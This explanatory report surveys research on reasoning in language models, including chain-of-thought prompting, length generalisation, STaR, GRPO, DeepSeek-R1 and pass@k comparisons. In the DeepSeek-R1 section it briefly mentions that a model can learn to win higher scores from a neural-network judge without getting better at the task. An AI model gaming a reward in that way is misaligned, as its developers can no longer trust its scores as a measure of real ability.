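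Both versions were nearly perfect on new problems within their trained range but failed on larger ones, and the version trained with steps failed completely. The same happened with logic puzzles about who lives in which house, and with choosing numbers from a list to get the largest sum without picking two neighbours. In the list task, the training lists had up to five numbers and the test lists had six to ten. Worked solutions in GPT-4's prompt raised its accuracy at most problem sizes, but its accuracy still fell towards zero as the problems grew.

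Some networks start to generalise long after they have fitted their training data, an effect called grokking. To test whether GPT-3 would do this, Dziri and colleagues spent $50,000 training it for 60 passes on multiplication problems without worked steps, and $40,000 for 40 passes on problems with them. Neither run improved results outside the trained range.

Extending the range of training problems instead would have cost far more. Covering every multiplication up to five digits by five takes about 9.1 billion examples, and the researchers estimated that training on them would cost $12 million without steps and $700 million with them. The second figure looks too high, since their own count of 250 tokens per example implies about $180 million for the same four passes through the data. Even $180 million is a lot to pay for training that would leave out slightly larger problems.

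To explain the failure, Dziri and colleagues drew each calculation as a graph in which every number leads to the numbers computed from it. In 7 × 49, the 7 and the 9 lead to 63, which splits into a 3 to write down and a 6 to carry. The 7 and the 4 lead to 28, and adding the 6 gives 34, so the answer is 343. They counted how often each part of a test problem's graph, along with everything that led to it, had appeared in training. Parts of problems the model got right had appeared far more often than parts of problems it got wrong. They concluded that the model was matching pieces it had seen before and had not learned a method that works for problems of any size.

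Some digits of a product are also predictable without doing the whole calculation. Dziri and colleagues measured this with relative information gain:

(H(Y) − H(Y given X)) / H(Y)

Here Y is a digit of the answer, X is some of the digits in the question, and H is the uncertainty about Y. The result is 1 if X determines Y and 0 if X gives no information about it. In 47 × 86, the final 7 and 6 determine that the answer ends in 2, so the gain for the last digit is 1. The first digits of the two numbers give a gain of about 0.79 for the first digit of the answer, while the two final digits give only about 0.1 for the second-to-last digit. The models had evidently learned these patterns, because they often got the first and last digits right in answers that were otherwise wrong.

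On four-digit by two-digit problems, which were outside the range used for training with steps, 82.3% of the correct final answers came after at least one mistake in the steps.

Dziri and colleagues add a mathematical argument about errors that build up. Suppose each step goes wrong with probability ε, and a wrong result comes right again by luck with probability at most c. The chance sₙ of being correct after n steps then satisfies

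sₙ ≤ (1 − ε − c) × sₙ₋₁ + c

If a model gets 2% of steps wrong and never recovers by luck, its chance of a correct result is 36% after 50 steps and under 2% after 200. This limits any model that makes independent mistakes and never checks its work. Such mistakes would cause a gradual decline, but GPT-3's accuracy fell sharply just past the trained range, so something else must also have gone wrong.

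### Eight worked examples in the prompt

While these attempts at training struggled with length, prompting with worked examples did surprisingly well. Wei and colleagues put their eight arithmetic examples in the prompt and tested models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion weights, scored 17.9% when the examples showed only answers and 56.9% when they showed the reasoning. The best fine-tuned system at the time, which combined a fine-tuned GPT-3 with a second model trained to pick the best of many attempted solutions, scored 55%.

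PaLM's win over fine-tuning is not clear-cut, because PaLM has three times as many weights as GPT-3. Prompted GPT-3 scored 46.9%, below the fine-tuned system, although OpenAI's code-writing model Codex scored 63.1% with the same prompt. On four other sets of word problems, prompted PaLM beat the best fine-tuned system on two and trailed by about two points or less on the other two. Still, prompting with eight examples roughly matched systems trained specifically for the task.

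Wei and colleagues also tested what the chains contributed. LaMDA, another Google model, with 137 billion weights, scored 14.3% on GSM8K with reasoning in its examples and 6.5% without. It scored 6.4% when a row of dots replaced the reasoning, 5.4% when a bare equation did, and 6.1% when the reasoning came after the answer. So the extra tokens alone didn't help, and the examples had to spell out the reasoning before the answer.

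Small models did not benefit from examples that included reasoning. The accuracy of a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion weights fell from 4.0% to 2.4% with such examples, and Wei and colleagues found that small models wrote fluent chains of reasoning that made no sense.

"Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models" used two toy tasks to test whether models could solve longer problems than those in the prompt. In one, the model joins the last letters of the words in a name, so "Amy Brown" becomes "yn". The examples in the prompt all used two-word names. When the examples included reasoning, PaLM got nearly every two-word name right, 94.8% of three-word names and 63.0% of four-word names. When they gave only answers, it failed on the longer names. In the other task, a coin starts heads up, several people either flip it or leave it alone, and the model must say whether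 it is still heads up. Examples with reasoning about two people also helped the larger models with three and four people.

The choice of examples sometimes mattered a lot. On the coin task, LaMDA scored 99.6% with chains written by one of Wei's co-authors and 71.4% with chains written by another. Two co-authors failed to write a prompt that got a model to reverse a list of five items, but a third wrote one that worked perfectly.

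### The same problems with training and with prompting

Anil, Wu and colleagues (2022) compared the two approaches directly in *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models*, using LaMDA on two tasks that require keeping track of something over many steps.

One task was parity, which means deciding whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. The scratchpad records the running answer after each digit. For the string 1 1 0 1 1 0 1 1, it reads 1 0 0 1 0 0 1 0, and the final 0 means that the number of ones is even. The other task was variable assignment, in which each line of a short program sets a variable to true or false, often depending on earlier variables, and the model has to give the final value.

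Anil and colleagues tested each method on problems the same length as its examples and on longer ones, and checked whether larger models did better. In the "fine-tuning with examples in the input" rows, a few solved problems came before each training problem.

| Method | Same length | Longer | Better in larger models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, answers only | Nearly perfect | Poor | No |
| Prompting, answers only | Poor | Poor | No |
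| Fine-tuning with examples in the input, answers only | Nearly perfect | Poor | No |
| Fine-tuning with steps | Nearly perfect | Poor | No |
| Prompting with steps | Fair | Fair | Yes |
| Fine-tuning with examples in the input, with steps | Nearly perfect | Nearly perfect on parity, poor on variable assignment | Yes |

One study fine-tuned models with 244 million to 64 billion weights on parity, using strings of 10 to 21 digits, and tested them on strings of 3 to 40. Every model failed on the longer strings in much the same way. A model's score at familiar lengths did not predict how badly it would fail. Changing the learning rate or the number of examples per training step barely affected that score but made a large difference on longer strings.

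Another experiment points to the cause. Anil and colleagues fixed the length at 30 digits and trained on strings with 10 to 20 ones. The model was perfect within that range and no better than guessing outside it. It had probably learned to count all the ones at once and remember which totals were odd, which works for 17 ones but not for 23. BERT similarly learned to count rules instead of following them.

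Training with steps should have prevented this, because the running answer removes the need to count. Anil and colleagues looked for other causes. A model might handle positions badly in texts longer than any it trained on, or might stop too early because its training examples always ended sooner. They padded every string and scratchpad with blanks to the same total length, so that the digit needed at each step was always the same distance away. This helped, but the models still did much worse on longer strings.

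Given a string longer than any in training, the model made errors even in its first few steps, which it always got right on shorter strings. Errors building up over many steps can't explain these early mistakes. Anil and colleagues concluded that the extra digits distracted the model because it had not learned a general way to find the next digit it needed.

For prompting, they turned parity into the coin task and gave worked examples to an untuned LaMDA with 128 billion weights. The chains listed each person in turn with the state of the coin after each one, whereas those of Wei and colleagues counted the flips and then determined whether the total was odd. With short examples of this kind, the model could write correct chains of 20 steps, though not every time. It followed the pattern of the examples and only had to fill in the right state on each line.

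Ordinary fine-tuning on these chains improved the model's accuracy on short problems but made it worse than the untuned model on long ones. Fine-tuning with examples in the input improved it at all lengths. On variable assignment, where the untuned model was poor, both kinds of fine-tuning failed on longer programs. Anil and colleagues suggest that training can strengthen a procedure the model already follows, but that a model learning a new procedure picks up shortcuts. To test this, they rewrote the coin task in an artificial notation that the untuned model handled badly, and fine-tuning with examples then failed at longer lengths too. They regard their explanation as a hypothesis that needs more careful testing, and the evidence comes from only two tasks.

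Nye and colleagues' results on addition only partly fit this picture, because their fine-tuned models could handle numbers longer than those in training. But they tested only one and two digits beyond the training range, whereas Anil and colleagues went to about twice the training length. Theory also suggests that the answer depends on the task. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (2025) shows how long the training examples must be to guarantee that a learner can handle all longer ones, and that length rises with the complexity of the underlying rule. Some tasks generalise only when they are set up differently for learning.

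### Where examples in the prompt fail

Examples in a prompt can show a model how to carry out a reasoning step without showing it how to choose the right one. Saparov and He (2022) tested this in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* with ProntoQA, a set of logic problems that a program generates from simple rules. In one problem, Fae is a cat, cats are carnivores, carnivores are mammals, and carnivores are not herbivorous. The model has to decide whether the statement "Fae is not herbivorous" is true. Most of the problems used invented creatures such as a "wumpus", so that the model couldn't rely on what it already knew about animals.

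Each prompt contained eight problems with full reasoning. The main model was a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. The sentences had fixed forms, so a program could translate every step the model wrote into logic and check it. On five-step problems about invented creatures, 93.2% of the steps followed exactly from the given facts by the rule used in the examples.

The most common first mistake in the model's failed proofs was a valid step that did not lead to the answer. For example, after working out that Fae is a carnivore, it might add that Fae is a mammal. The longer the model stayed off the right path, the less likely it was to return. On five-step problems with the facts listed in the reverse of the order needed, its accuracy fell to that of guessing. With true facts about real animals, it did as well on five-step problems as on three-step ones, because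 it could use what it already knew to skip steps.

Adding examples of a search taking a wrong path and backtracking did not fix the problem. A chain or scratchpad records one line of working, and *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, points out that neither keeps alternatives open. Prompting methods such as Tree of Thoughts, in which the model develops and compares several lines, were meant to fill this gap. Huang and colleagues' curriculum tackled the same weakness through training, by giving models practice at finding the next useful step.

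Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *Chain of Thoughtlessness?*, studied how closely the examples have to match the problem. They used Blocksworld, a planning exercise in which blocks must be moved one at a time into a given arrangement. In the simplest version, every block starts on the table and the goal is a single stack, so the model only has to stack the blocks in the order given. The worked examples had two or three blocks, and the 261 test problems had 3 to 20.

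The prompts ran from the very general to the very specific:

| Prompt | GPT-4 | GPT-4-Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| The problem alone | 3.8% | 19.1% | 10.0% |
| "Let's think step by step" added | 5.0% | 21.0% | 10.3% |
| Examples of checking a plan, for any planning problem | 6.9% | 15.3% | 4.6% |
| Examples of a method for any block problem | 51.3% | 37.1% | 37.1% |
| Examples of building one stack from the table | 59.3% | 40.6% | 24.5% |

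Stechly and colleagues conclude that reasoning in the prompt helps only when it is very specific to the problem. But in their own results, a prompt giving a method for any block problem, which is to take everything apart and rebuild it, did nearly as well as the narrowest prompt on GPT-4 and better on Claude 3 Opus. The stronger evidence of prompting's limits is that accuracy fell with every prompt as the stacks grew, although the method in the examples works for any number of blocks and an ordinary planning program solved every problem.

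They then tested GPT-4-Turbo on longer versions of Wei and colleagues' toy tasks. The model did well on the coin task, making no mistakes with up to four possible flips and first falling below 90% accuracy at 31. On joining last letters, the gain from reasoning disappeared as the lists of words got longer. Its answers for longer lists still tended to contain the right letters, but in the wrong order or number. Small changes to the task also lowered accuracy. Across all lengths, the model scored 51% on last letters but only 26% when it had to take the first letter of the first word, the second letter of the second, and so on.

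Correct reasoning in the examples helped only slightly. Examples with correct chains gave 98.9% on the coin task, compared with 96.8% for incorrect ones, and 51.1% compared with 48.2% on last letters. Stechly and colleagues argue that the examples mainly teach the model what an answer should look like.

They also tested long arithmetic expressions in which every intermediate result is a single digit. There are only 118 such one-step sums, and all five models, including two small Llama models, got every one right. GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy still fell on long expressions, so mistakes in the sums were not the cause. This counts against Dziri and colleagues' argument about accumulating errors, though the model could still have made mistakes copying the rest of the expression from one line to the next.

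*LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them* (2025) described similar failures on the Game of 24, where the player must combine four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. Leading models given worked examples wrote solutions in the same style but often did not reach 24.

### A thousand proofs written by people

The training experiments so far used steps that a program generated for one narrow task. Human-written chains cover a much wider range of reasoning, and some evidence suggests that what a model learns from them carries over to other problems.

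In *P-FOLIO*, Yu, Han and colleagues (2024) collected 1,430 proofs for logic problems based on realistic stories. One problem is to decide whether a certain house can be a skyscraper or a haunted house without being a mansion. Six students with a background in logic wrote the proofs. In each step, they drew a new conclusion from one or two earlier statements, wrote it in English and named the rule they had used. Proofs of up to five steps took about five minutes each, and longer ones took about an hour. The whole set therefore took roughly 460 hours to write, while a prompt needs only a handful of proofs.

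Yu and colleagues fine-tuned Flan-T5-Large, a small Google model, and the version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights on about 70% of the problems, once with only the right answers and once with the proofs as well. They tested both models on new problems from the same source and on three outside sets: the hand-written problems about birds and electrical circuits from Clark and colleagues, ProntoQA, and bAbI, a set of short deduction puzzles.

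| Test problems | Flan-T5-Large, answers only | Flan-T5-Large, with proofs | Llama 3, answers only | Llama 3, with proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same source | 65.9% | 67.5% | 70.2% | 76.3% |
| Birds and circuits | 53.4% | 60.8% | 60.8% | 66.7% |
| ProntoQA | 33.0% | 41.0% | 76.1% | 80.6% |
| bAbI | 44.7% | 50.3% | 85.1% | 87.9% |

Training with proofs raised scores in every case, by 3 to 8 points on the outside sets. Part of this gain may not come from training. The untuned Llama 3 also scored 2 to 4 points higher on those sets in the runs with proofs, probably because those runs asked for reasoning before the answer. On bAbI, the untuned model gained more than the tuned model. The result for Flan-T5-Large on ProntoQA is stronger evidence that training with proofs helped, because the untuned model scored under 7% with or without proofs.

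This doesn't contradict Anil and colleagues, who tested whether training carries over to longer problems. The three outside sets mainly test whether it carries over to other subjects and wording. Most of the proofs are short, and only 4% have more than ten steps.

Yu and colleagues also gave GPT-4 the same kind of proofs as examples in its prompt. It scored 65.2% with no examples, 68.1% with five and 80.6% with 60, which was as many as would fit. The last score is higher than the 76.3% that Llama 3 reached after training on about a thousand, though GPT-4 was a much stronger model to start with. GPT-4 also did worse on longer problems. It solved most of those with up to five steps and about half of those with six to ten, but none with 16 or more.

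Human proofs can also contain mistakes. The students checked each other's work, yet the sample proof Yu and colleagues printed has a step that relies on a nonexistent statement, D10. *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References* (2026) describes a way to translate each step into formal logic so a program can check whether its conclusion follows from the statements it cites. A check can fail even when the student was right, because earlier work found errors in the formal versions of the original problems.

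### What has changed in newer models

Most of these experiments used models that reasoned in steps only if trained to or shown how. Recent reasoning models do it without being shown, and some have a setting to turn it on or off. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) compares models on planning questions with this setting on and off. Its prompt still includes up to two solved examples and an instruction to list the candidates, check them and then stop.

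Models no longer need examples that match the problem, at least for some kinds of question. GPT-5 got nearly perfect scores in Ku's law-school test with no solved problems in its prompts. The coin task was hardly a challenge by 2024, when GPT-4-Turbo could follow about 30 flips with Wei and colleagues' original examples.

Malek and colleagues' altered puzzles showed that the best reasoning models were still copying familiar patterns in July 2025. Dziri and colleagues had described similar copying in GPT-3, but of pieces of a multiplication rather than whole puzzles. It is less clear how well current models handle very long working. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* still lists long working as a weakness of scratchpads, but it cites the 2021 paper by Nye and colleagues, not a test of newer models.

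Researchers don't seem to have repeated Anil and colleagues' full comparison on a model from 2025 or 2026, so it remains open whether fine-tuning such a model on reasoning steps would still fail on longer problems. The comparison would also mean something different now, because the LaMDA model that Anil and colleagues prompted was trained on general text, whereas a current reasoning model has already been trained extensively on its own reasoning chains, with rewards for correct answers.

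## Does reinforcement learning on correct answers remove the need for reasoning prompts?

Reinforcement learning on correct answers has largely removed the need to show a model how to reason through problems whose answers a program can check. Users still have to state the task and the form of the answer. Much of the effort that once went into prompts now goes into designing rewards.

Supervised fine-tuning on reasoning chains needs a person or a program to supply the chains. In outcome reinforcement learning, the model writes its own, so training needs only questions, correct answers and a way to check the model's answers against them.

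### Keeping the chains that reach the right answer

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, tried an early version of this idea on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights. They had thousands of questions with known answers, but only about ten examples with written reasoning. Each round of their method had four steps:

1. Put the examples in the prompt and have the model write a chain and an answer for every question.
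2. Throw away every chain that ends in a wrong answer.
3. Fine-tune the original model on the chains that remain.
4. Start again with the tuned model.

The tuned model usually solves some questions that the previous one missed, so the next training set is larger. Progress stops when the model can't solve any new questions, because a failed question adds nothing to the training set. To get past this point, Zelikman and colleagues gave the model the right answer to each missed question as a hint and asked for a chain leading to it. They then trained on that chain with the hint removed from the prompt.

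On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five options each, GPT-J scored 36.6% with worked examples in its prompt and 60.0% after fine-tuning on answers alone. STaR raised its score to 72.5%, close to the 73.0% of a fine-tuned GPT-3, which is about 30 times larger. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, STaR reached only 10.7%, but fine-tuning on answers alone reached 5.8%.

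The method also worked on long addition. With worked examples in its prompt, GPT-J got fewer than 1% of two-digit sums right. After 16 rounds of training, it got 89.5% of sums with one to five digits right, compared with 76.3% for a model trained on answers alone. When Zelikman and colleagues added longer numbers to the training, the model also solved many nine- and ten-digit sums, which it had never trained on.

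Keeping reasoning chains because their final answers are correct lets some bad reasoning through. Random guessing on CommonsenseQA is right a fifth of the time, and some of the chains just asserted that the chosen option had whatever property the question asked for. Sampling more varied chains made this worse, because more of them reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. On addition, the scratchpads became meaningless and the model stopped improving.

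STaR also depended on a prompt. It needed written examples to start the first round, and it failed with models too weak to learn from them, such as GPT-2. Keeping the examples in the prompt during training raised the CommonsenseQA score from 69.9% to 72.5% and kept later chains closer in style to the originals.

### Comparing attempts at the same question

In STaR, a wrong chain has no effect on the model. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on DeepSeek's mathematics model with 7 billion weights, introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which also uses wrong chains, by training the model to make them less likely.

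For each question, the model writes a group of G rollouts, and each rollout gets a reward r. GRPO then computes an advantage for each one, which measures how much better it did than the rest of its group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

Suppose a model tries four times to answer how Florence is related to Betty and gets it right once. If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43.

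| Rollout | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | granddaughter | 1 | +1.73 |
| 2 | sister | 0 | −0.58 |
| 3 | daughter | 0 | −0.58 |
| 4 | grandmother | 0 | −0.58 |

Training raises the probability of every token in rollout 1, with a weight of 1.73, and lowers the probability of every token in the other three, with a weight of 0.58. The weights don't depend on whether the reasoning steps are correct, so if rollout 1 reached "granddaughter" through a false claim about Gregorio, training makes that claim more likely too.

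If three of the four attempts were right, each right one would get an advantage of +0.58 and the wrong one −1.73, so an attempt with the rarer outcome always counts for more. If all four attempts had the same reward, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the question, so a useful training question is one the current model gets right only some of the time. *RePO* (2025) identifies these zero advantages as a weakness of GRPO, most visible on tasks that are much too easy or much too hard.

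This is the score-function estimate used for tuning chains of model calls, with the group's average reward as the baseline. GRPO adds two limits on how far the model can move in one update. Let ρᵢ be the probability that the updated model gives to rollout i, divided by the probability under the model that wrote it. Training then maximises the average over the group of

min(ρᵢ Aᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aᵢ) − β KL

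The clip function keeps ρᵢ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2, training gains nothing by raising rollout 1's probability above 1.2 times its old value. This limit makes sense because the rewards come from the old model's rollouts and become a poorer guide as the new model moves away from it. The KL term measures how far the model's probabilities have drifted from those of a saved reference copy, and β sets the size of the penalty for that drift.

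PPO, the older algorithm that GRPO adapts, gets its baseline from a second model that estimates how well an unfinished rollout will turn out. This model is often as large as the one being trained, and its estimates are especially hard to get right for long reasoning, where a chain may later correct its own mistakes. GRPO avoids the second model but usually needs more rollouts per question, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). *DeepSeekMath* used 64. In DeepSeek's own comparison, PPO came close to GRPO after careful tuning of one setting, so GRPO's main advantage is that it needs fewer computing resources.

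Reinforcement learning with GRPO raised the accuracy of DeepSeek's mathematics model from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems. Accuracy also rose from 84.6% to 88.8% on a Chinese school mathematics test that was not part of this training. But DeepSeek had already fine-tuned the model on 776,000 worked solutions, so these results don't show whether rewards could replace written reasoning chains.

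### R1-Zero

A year later, DeepSeek left out the worked solutions. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes applying GRPO directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model that had only been pretrained. DeepSeek-V3-Base is a mixture of experts with 671 billion weights, of which 37 billion are active for each token. DeepSeek called the trained model R1-Zero.

R1-Zero used one prompt template, a few sentences long, for every question. The template described a conversation in which an assistant thinks about the problem and then answers, and specified separate pairs of tags for the thinking and the answer. It contained no solved examples or advice on how to think.

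The reward was the equally weighted sum of an accuracy score and a score for using the tags. Programs computed both, comparing mathematical answers with a reference answer and running code against hidden tests. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because it had no reliable way to check them. It also avoided using another neural network to judge reasoning, because a model can learn to get higher scores from such a judge without getting better at the task.

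R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps with 16 rollouts for each of 32 questions per step, or about 5.3 million rollouts in total. Its score on AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from a competition for strong American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% with a single attempt at each problem. Taking the most common answer from 16 attempts raised it to 86.7%. Both scores are well above the average human competitor's.

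The chains grew longer throughout training. Both length and accuracy jumped after step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum rollout length to 65,536 tokens. The model also began to check its work and try other approaches, although the template did not call for this and the reward did not score it. At one point in training, it suddenly started using the word "wait" much more often. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) notes that phrases starting with "wait" or "alternatively" often mark where the model reconsiders something it has written.

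Pretraining probably supplied much of this reasoning, although DeepSeek presents it as having emerged from rewards alone. The company says the base model's pretraining data included a great deal of mathematics and code, as well as web pages with many answers written by OpenAI's models. Reinforcement learning may have brought out and strengthened ways of reasoning the model already had.

R1-Zero also mixed English and Chinese in the same chain, and its reasoning was often hard to read. It was weak at writing and general questions. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a length limit, it followed all the instructions in a prompt only 46.6% of the time.

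### Written chains in the final model

To fix these habits, DeepSeek brought written chains back for the released model, DeepSeek-R1. It collected thousands of reasoning problems, had R1-Zero write several chains for each, and kept those that were correct and readable. People rewrote some of these in a conversational style, then another model rewrote more in the same style and people checked them. DeepSeek fine-tuned on this small set before starting a new round of reinforcement learning.

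DeepSeek later fine-tuned the model on about 800,000 more examples. About 600,000 of these were reasoning chains the model had written itself, filtered to keep only those with correct answers, as in STaR. A final round of reinforcement learning also used reward models for helpfulness and safety.

| Test | R1-Zero | After the first written chains | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 59.0% | 79.8% |
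| Chinese high-school olympiad, 2024 | 88.1% | 58.0% | 78.8% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 75.8% | 66.1% | 71.5% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 46.6% | 71.7% | 83.3% |

The first written chains made the model much better at following instructions but much worse at mathematics, and further training recovered most of the loss. DeepSeek-R1 still scored lower than R1-Zero on the olympiad and science questions. The written chains therefore mainly made the model easier to read and better at following instructions. People edited the reasoning style the model had developed on its own, which is far less work than writing the solutions.

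DeepSeek also added a reward for keeping each chain in one language, measured by the share of its words in that language. The reward made the chains easier to read but slightly lowered accuracy.

### What happens when the rules change

Anil and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on reasoning steps were nearly perfect on problems of familiar length and poor on longer ones. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) changed the rules of a task instead of its length. They compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on Llama-3.2-Vision, an 11-billion-weight model that can also read images.

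In their card game, the model gets four playing cards and has to combine their values to make 24, using each card once. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 during the test. For a jack, a queen and two twos, 10 + 10 + 2 + 2 works under the training rule, but the test rule requires something like 11 + 12 + 2 ÷ 2.

The other task was to follow directions through the streets of real cities. The model trained with compass directions such as "northeast" and then had to use relative ones such as "slightly right". Both tasks had a text version and a version with images. The scores below are the share of hands solved for the card game and the share of correct moves for navigation, all under the changed rules.

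| Task | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

Fine-tuning made the model worse, while reinforcement learning with the same amount of computation made it better. Since the prompt stated the new rule each time, the test also measured whether the model still followed its prompt, which it evidently did much less after fine-tuning.

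It is less clear why reinforcement learning preserved this ability, because the rule never changed during either kind of training. A plausible reason is that reinforcement learning only strengthens chains the model already writes, and many of those start from the rule in the prompt. Fine-tuning instead trains the model to copy fixed solutions, which it can do without using the rule.

Reinforcement learning also did better than fine-tuning when only the images changed. Reinforcement learning on black cards raised the share of red-card hands the model solved from 23.6% to 41.2%, while fine-tuning lowered it to 13.7%. Reinforcement learning on routes in New York raised the share of routes it completed in a worldwide set from 16.7% to 77.8%.

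Under the new card rule, the model gained only about three points and still failed on most hands. The runs also used a checker that marked each answer right or wrong and let the model try again. Performance under the new rule improved by 6.0 points with up to ten checks, but by only 0.5 with one. Much of the benefit therefore came from practice at correcting mistakes.

Chu and colleagues still needed supervised fine-tuning. When they applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, every run failed because the model wrote long, rambling replies from which the program couldn't extract an answer to reward. DeepSeek's much larger base model didn't have this problem. In Chu's experiments, too much supervised fine-tuning also damaged the model's ability to handle new rules, and reinforcement learning couldn't restore it.

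### Does the training add ability?

If reinforcement learning strengthens chains that a model already writes, it may not let the model solve anything new. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) tests this with a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is right. If a model solves a problem with probability p per attempt, then

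pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Imagine two problems. The base model solves problem A 20% of the time and problem B 2% of the time. After reinforcement learning, the model solves A 90% of the time but never solves B. The average pass@k over the two problems is:

| Attempts allowed | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 45% |
| 9 | 52% | 50% |
| 100 | 93% | 50% |

The trained model does far better on a single attempt, but the base model can solve more problems if it has enough attempts. The paper reports this pattern across several model families, model sizes and training algorithms. It concludes that the base models already had all the reasoning paths of the trained models, and that training removed some of the base models' correct paths.

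Verma (2026) reaches the same conclusion in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a book about training models on one or a few GPUs, in a chapter titled "RL Sharpens. It Does Not Expand". In September 2026, researchers were still studying whether the crossing point in such comparisons is real, as in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026).

A high pass@k can come from luck as well as ability. Ten blind guesses at a question with four options will include the right answer 94% of the time. A base model that makes a hundred attempts may therefore look more capable than it is, at least where answers are easy to guess. Someone who doesn't know the answer also can't tell which of the hundred attempts to believe. Raising the chance of success in one attempt from 20% to 90%, as on problem A, is therefore a large practical gain even if it adds no new ability.

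These results also come from particular models and training runs, so they don't prove that reinforcement learning can never teach something new. But if the base model never solves a problem, it learns nothing from that problem under GRPO with a right-or-wrong reward. It would have to gain the new ability from easier problems that lead up to the hard one.

### A thousand chosen examples

If most of the ability is already in the base model, a small amount of supervised fine-tuning might also bring it out. Two 2025 projects, s1 and LIMO, got models to write long reasoning chains by fine-tuning them on about a thousand carefully chosen examples, without reinforcement learning. For s1, researchers selected 1,000 difficult problems from 59,000 collected from 16 sources. DeepSeek's supervised set for R1 was about 800 times larger.

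Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hint Tuning*, tested the s1 examples on four models that already reasoned at length. Averaged over five mathematics tests, their scores changed as follows:

| Model | Weights | Before | After tuning on the s1 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Thinking | 4 billion | 59.3% | 51.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 7 billion | 40.7% | 43.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 14 billion | 48.3% | 51.8% |
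| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 32 billion | 51.6% | 57.2% |

The three models that improved had previously learned from reasoning chains written by DeepSeek-R1, which also wrote the chains in this version of the s1 examples. The Qwen model, which reasoned differently, got worse. So the effect of a thousand examples may depend on how closely they resemble what the model already writes.

Fan and colleagues tested this more directly by tuning a small reasoning model on 1,000 chains. The model solved 15 of the 30 problems in AIME 2025 and 16 of 30 in another competition, HMMT 2025, after training on chains it had written itself. It solved 13 and 8 after training on chains written by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model. They suggest that another model's notation and level of detail are hard to imitate, so the smaller model has to learn a new style while also learning to reason better.

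The evidence is weaker than those numbers make it look. The difference on AIME is only two problems, and tuning on another set of chains from outside the model gave scores of 14 and 15, one problem fewer than the model's own chains on each test. The tuning was also meant to shorten the reasoning. It cut the average chain on AIME from 22,000 tokens to 7,500, and the model had solved 22 of those problems before any tuning. The result is therefore little evidence about which chains would make a model reason better at full length.

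The same experiment raises a doubt about filtering chains by their answers, as STaR and DeepSeek did. Of the model's 1,000 chains, 421 reached the right answer. Training on only those gave 13 and 10 correct solutions, compared with 15 and 16 for all 1,000. Fan and colleagues think that failed attempts at hard problems still contain useful reasoning, such as ways of breaking a problem down and noticing errors. But the filtered set was less than half the size and left out most of the long attempts, so the full set's advantage may not have come from the wrong answers themselves.

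### What the prompt still does

*DeepSeek-R1* advises users to describe the problem directly and specify the form of the answer. Worked examples in the prompt consistently made the model perform worse. Such examples were the best way to get good reasoning from the earlier GPT-3 and PaLM, but R1-Zero's template contained none, and R1 already has a way of reasoning that short examples may disrupt.

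Reinforcement learning can make a model better at using the information in a prompt, but users still have to state the task because the model can't infer it. In Chu and colleagues' card game, for example, the correct answer depends on how much a jack is worth, and only the prompt specifies that.

The prompt can also set how much effort a model spends, though instructions alone do this poorly. Fan and colleagues prompted four models to think within 8,000 tokens. The Qwen model's average chain shrank only from 19,700 tokens to 18,400, and its accuracy hardly changed. The 32-billion-weight model shortened its chains more, from 12,700 tokens to 10,700, but its average mathematics score fell from 51.6% to 48.3%. On graduate-level science questions, the same instruction lowered the three R1-Distill models' scores by 3 to 8 points.

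Training worked better. Tuning the 32-billion-weight model on chains cut to the length each problem seemed to need reduced its use to 9,200 tokens, with a score of 50.9%. Many reasoning models now offer an effort setting separate from the prompt text. This setting relies on the model having learned during training what each level means. The user has to choose a level but doesn't have to describe it in words.

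A third remaining use of prompts is to set the output format. The format matters during training as well as afterwards, because a program can reward only answers it can find. R1-Zero got its format from the prompt template, and Chu and colleagues' model got it from supervised fine-tuning.

The exact wording of a prompt seems to matter less than it did, since GPT-5's scores were steady across Ku's three law-school prompts. DeepSeek says that R1 is sensitive to prompts, but the two findings are compatible because Ku's prompts contained no worked examples and the questions had a fixed set of options.

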